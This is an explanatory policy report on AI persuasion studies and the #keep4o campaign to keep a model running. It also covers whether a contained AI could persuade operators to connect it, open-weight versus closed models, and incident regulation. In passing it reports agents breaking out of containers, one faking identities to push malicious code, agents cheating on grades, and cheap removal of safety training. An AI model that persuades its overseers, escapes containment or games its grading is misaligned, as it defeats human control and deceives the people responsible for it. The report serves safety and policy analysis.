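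| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

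The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. But these were some of the best-prepared debaters in the world, which suggests that modest output limits may not be enough.

Accuracy mattered much less than quantity. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were poor at noticing them. An operator who knows the subject might do better, but Alice would be in much the same position as the participants.

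The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This is reassuring about distant elections but less so about containment, because an operator needs to stay persuaded only long enough to open a connection.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional canvassers by 7p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

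### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments knew what they were there to discuss. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot whose purpose was hidden from users. They built a general-purpose assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

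The covert campaign moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale of three questions, the covert effect was just detectable and about a tenth as large as the open one.

The assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never encountered the argument. But users whose habits gave it more openings were no more persuaded, so a lack of opportunities can't fully explain the result. Passing remarks are probably less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also became slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and less willing to keep using it.

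Operators might be easier to influence than these users. Someone who tests an AI system discusses its tasks, tools and restrictions all day, so the system could bring up its own containment without seeming to change the subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant secretly instructed to favour it. The effect was about five times as large as that of the eight-week campaign, and some of it remained three weeks later. The researchers also kept the campaign restrained and steered the assistant only with written instructions, so a model trained to persuade might have a larger effect.

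### From changing opinions to breaking rules

Participants in these experiments weren't asked to break any rules. Survey respondents lost nothing by changing a number, and donors gave part of a small bonus to a well-known charity. An operator who connects a contained system risks being fired and knows that the system may be trying to manipulate people. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI might influence the people who audit it, but they didn't test this.

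During the UK AI Security Institute's test in July, an agent invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing a chatbot called LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient. He found it a lawyer and published his conversations with it, and Google fired him for violating its employment and data security policies. There is no sign that LaMDA planned any of this or gained any new access. But Lemoine broke his employer's rules for the sake of a model much weaker than those of 2026.

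Containment can fail if one person gives in once, so average effects are also the wrong measure here. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 operators each have 20 conversations a day with a system, 250 days a year. If each conversation had a one-in-a-million chance of persuading the operator to open a connection, the chance of at least one success in a year would be nearly 40%. An experiment with a few thousand participants could not detect a rate that low.

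An operator could defeat technical isolation just by dismissing an alarm or approving a change without reading it properly, and tired people do both without any persuasion.

### Users who campaign for a model

Outside the laboratory, some users have already organised to keep a model running. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a flattering model that featured in many reports of harm, with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The campaign was still active that October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One campaigner was asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that define it, so that people could run it themselves.

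Some of the protesters were attached to the model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared it to a friend and "cried all morning". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that people objected because they had lost a companion and because they had built GPT-4o into their work. When users lost the choice of model, their complaints became a protest about users' rights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the movement by subject. Around 11% concerned petitions and other collective action, and 10% users' rights and AI governance.

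*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, attachment is a safety problem, and protecting vulnerable users also helps to prevent catastrophe. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a popular model may hesitate to withdraw it if many customers will be grieving and angry. Devoted users might also give a model money, passwords or a computer to run on. If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, it could never fully withdraw the model again.

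The opposing view is that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was ordinary consumer protest. Customers protest when companies withdraw things they like, even when the product couldn't have manipulated them. In 1985 they made Coca-Cola bring back its original recipe within three months. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users again complained, partly because they thought its replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Nobody has shown that GPT-4o's responses were aimed at winning defenders, and the campaigners used petitions and posts, which are legitimate ways to influence a company.

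The second view fits the evidence better so far. A laboratory's own staff are best placed to defeat its isolation, and an age limit or a suicide helpline would not stop an engineer from opening a connection. A lonely teenager usually has no access to an unreleased model. Joining the two problems can also weaken the case for solving either. Some of the states suing OpenAI over harm to teenagers have also asked for restrictions on self-improving models, but a finding that ChatGPT harmed a child would not show whether those models are dangerous. If governments treat grieving users as a security threat, those users will have another reason to hide how they feel.

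The two problems overlap in how developers train models. Making them less sycophantic would protect users with delusions and help operators who need an honest answer about whether a system is safe. Developers could also make it easier to withdraw a model by giving users notice and a way to export their work. Both measures are worthwhile even if no model ever tries to recruit its users.

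## Who can impose these restrictions, and do they bind open-weight models?

A developer can restrict a closed model because it runs on the developer's own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can connect it to the web, let it run code or offer it to children. The best open-weight models are four to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure, so limits on closed models delay some kinds of misuse by about that long. The main laws in force in Europe and the United States cover risk assessment and incident reporting, but none requires developers to keep models offline during training.

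### Who controls each kind of access

During training and testing, the developer decides what the model can access. Once the model is in a product, several parties share control. When ChatGPT searches the web, OpenAI's servers fetch the pages, so OpenAI can switch the feature off. But when another company builds a product on a model through an API, its own program may fetch the pages. The model's developer can stop serving that company or train the model not to make certain requests, but it can't cut the company's internet connection.

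Users also have some control. Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command, though a user can approve every command in advance. A government can order any of these parties to restrict access if it can find them.

| Access | Who controls it for a closed model | Who controls it once the weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet during training | The developer | The developer for the original training, and anyone who trains a copy further |
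| Internet and code in use | The developer in its own apps; otherwise the customer whose program carries out the requests | Whoever runs the copy |
| Research on new AI models | The developer, which can also suspend outside users | Whoever runs the copy, if they have enough chips |
| Contact with children | The company that runs the app | The company that runs the app, which could now be anyone |

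### What a developer gives up by publishing

The developer of a closed model can screen requests, suspend accounts and withdraw the model altogether. It can do none of this when someone runs a copy of an open-weight model on their own computer. The copy keeps the safeguards the developer trained into it, but others can remove them. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200. A licence can forbid such changes, but to enforce it the developer first has to find the person who made them.

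Publishing a model's weights also makes it easier for users to isolate the model completely. A hospital can run an open-weight model on a computer with no network connection, while most closed models need a link to the developer's servers. Open models help defenders too. Buie-Moltz reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that Hugging Face used its own open-source models to reconstruct the July break-in.

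The largest open-weight models are hard to run at home. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Most people therefore use such models through hosting companies, and a government could require those companies to screen for hacking or check ages. But these requirements would work only for a while. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the most capable models within a year.

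### How long a limit on closed models helps

Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. In hacking, the gap was six to seven months in October, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, even by accident.

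A model that is months behind the best ones can still be dangerous. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to write working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks were built from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and the newer Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models profitable.

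The gap's practical effect depends on the restriction. Suppose closed developers withhold a new hacking ability while software companies repair the flaws it could exploit. If open-weight models catch up in six months and the repairs take nine, attackers have three months to use that ability. The gap could be longer when a developer withholds its best model, as OpenAI did in September with GPT-6.1 Astra, because these comparisons mostly cover models that outsiders can test.

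Self-improvement also requires computing power. Someone who downloads a model gets a system that programs well, but not the chips to run thousands of experiments, so governments could still restrict large-scale AI research by monitoring data centres.

The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models does not protect children, because a year-old model is already fluent enough to imitate a boyfriend. Child-protection rules therefore have to bind the company that runs the chatbot app, whichever model it uses.

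Isolating a closed model during training protects outsiders from the developer's own agents, even if open-weight models remain unrestricted. Those agents may be more capable than any model the public can download.

### Two developers in one market

Competition can stop developers from adopting a restriction that they would all prefer. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers share a market worth $20 billion a year in profit. If only one restricts its products, customers worth $5 billion move to the other. The restriction costs $1 billion a year to run. A developer that stays open causes accidents that cost it $2 billion and its rival another $2 billion, because the public blames the whole industry. The yearly profits, in billions of dollars, are:

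| | B restricts | B stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restricts | A 9, B 9 | A 2, B 13 |
| A stays open | A 13, B 2 | A 6, B 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns $4 billion more by staying open, and the same is true of B. Both therefore stay open and earn $6 billion each, although each would have earned $9 billion if neither had stayed open.

A developer has reason to adopt restrictions alone only if its own accidents would cost it more than the lost customers and running costs combined, which here total $6 billion. Liability helps by making developers pay for harm to others, but even if developer A had to pay for all the damage it causes, it would owe only $4 billion. A serious incident could raise that figure by leading the company to expect the next accident to cost more.

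A rule that binds both developers keeps either from taking the other's customers, but it works less well if those customers can switch to an open-weight model that the rule doesn't cover.

Insurers could charge careful developers less, but they need a record of past losses to set a price, and the record for AI is short. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies.

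### What moved OpenAI and Anthropic

Customers don't see how a company trains its models, so isolating its laboratory directly drives away few of them, whereas isolating its product would drive away more. After the summer's break-ins, both companies also had reason to think another accident would do them more harm.

Before the incidents, competition worked against such restrictions. *AI agents are going rogue* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers attribute the agents' behaviour to training and testing choices driven partly by rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said the laboratories were "chasing shiny numbers" on benchmarks. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, and two colleagues suggested changing how agents are graded, which would be easier than isolating them. In OpenAI's July test, an agent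 that admitted defeat got the same failing grade as one caught cheating, so cheating carried no extra penalty.

Many insiders had thought isolation impractical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect force research teams to move into them. Сизов reports that Adler doubted the benefit would justify the burden on a company acting alone. A week after Fortune published his comments, OpenAI moved its frontier training offline. It avoided much of the disruption he described by cutting the models' tasks off from the internet while keeping some of the data centre's outside connections.

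The October moves show that incidents can change a developer's behaviour without a new law, though Anthropic and OpenAI could each reverse their decisions at any time. The moves are weaker evidence that developers will hold back when doing so loses them customers. Anthropic's announcement two weeks earlier may have made OpenAI's decision easier, but both companies were also responding to their own incidents and to pressure from Congress.

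Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* accuses the laboratories of professing support for a coordinated slowdown while they continue to train and release models. The criticism is right that the companies have kept their main business going, but it is too harsh on the pauses, which delayed real work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the measures also include slower releases and giving some models to selected partners first.

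### Does anyone have to be told?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Next Web concluded that Europe had already settled who must be told about such incidents before the summer's break-ins. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had written in July that no current policy on frontier AI would have required anyone to disclose the Hugging Face attack (Toner, 2026, in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*).

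Which of them is right about Europe depends on how regulators read the Act. The Act defines a serious incident by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so stolen credentials may not qualify. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The attack involved an OpenAI model that was already on sale and another that was not.

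The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. But the deadline runs from when the company learns of the breach, so it wouldn't have shortened the three months Anthropic took to notice its April incident. By late August, no European authority had publicly said it was notified of the break-ins. According to The Next Web, the enforcement unit has roughly 36 people.

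California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Another category covers models that deceive their developers, but generally excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Toner's claim therefore looks correct for California.

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 mentions cutting models off from the internet. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's code of practice suggests sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems, but developers can decide whether training uses the live web.

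Article 55 covers the most advanced open-weight models, because the Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to them. But the article's duties fall on the developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who alters a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a downloaded model to the web takes almost no computing power, so somebody who does this would generally not take on those duties.

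### Questions from Congress

Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic in August about its break-ins and found its reply insufficient. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had withheld its logs and had not told him how often its internally used models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. He asked whether Anthropic would hold back training runs until METR finished its review, and whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had guardrails that guaranteed the break-ins would not recur.

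A single member of Congress can't compel a company to answer, since that takes a subpoena. Anthropic still provided some answers. A week later it published its follow-up experiments and a fourth incident. In October it published cases from its internal use of Claude and said it had briefed the White House and notified the government agencies whose websites were involved. The company had already agreed to investigate further, so the letter may have had little to do with these disclosures.

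The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, would add mandatory incident reporting and independent audits. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia told Buie-Moltz that companies might hide problems if reporting them automatically led to punishment or a shutdown. The risk is real because Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records, and a company that feared penalties might not search. American aviation partly addresses this problem, since pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty for it. An AI law could likewise be lenient about accidents but punish companies that conceal them.

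Toner also wants outsiders to test each company's best internal model every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release it. Testing only before release would have missed the July attack.

### Release controls, state laws and a lawsuit

A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company couldn't restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

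The episode shows how quickly a government can restrict a closed model. It could not have done the same to an open-weight model, because people would have kept their copies, and American export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public. The framework also applies to releasing models, so a developer can train a model on the live internet outside the framework as long as the model stays in the laboratory.

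The federal government may also stop states from setting stricter rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them, but not those that protect children. Such a law would therefore threaten SB 53 and California's proposed limits on automated AI research more than the state's chatbot rules. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated, which Politico published in October 2026, would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

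On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

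Private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they have already lost money or property, which is hard for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If they won, the order would stop the training itself, which goes much further than isolation. But it would bind only the companies they sued. Moonshot and Z.ai could still publish models, and anyone could keep using the ones already downloaded.
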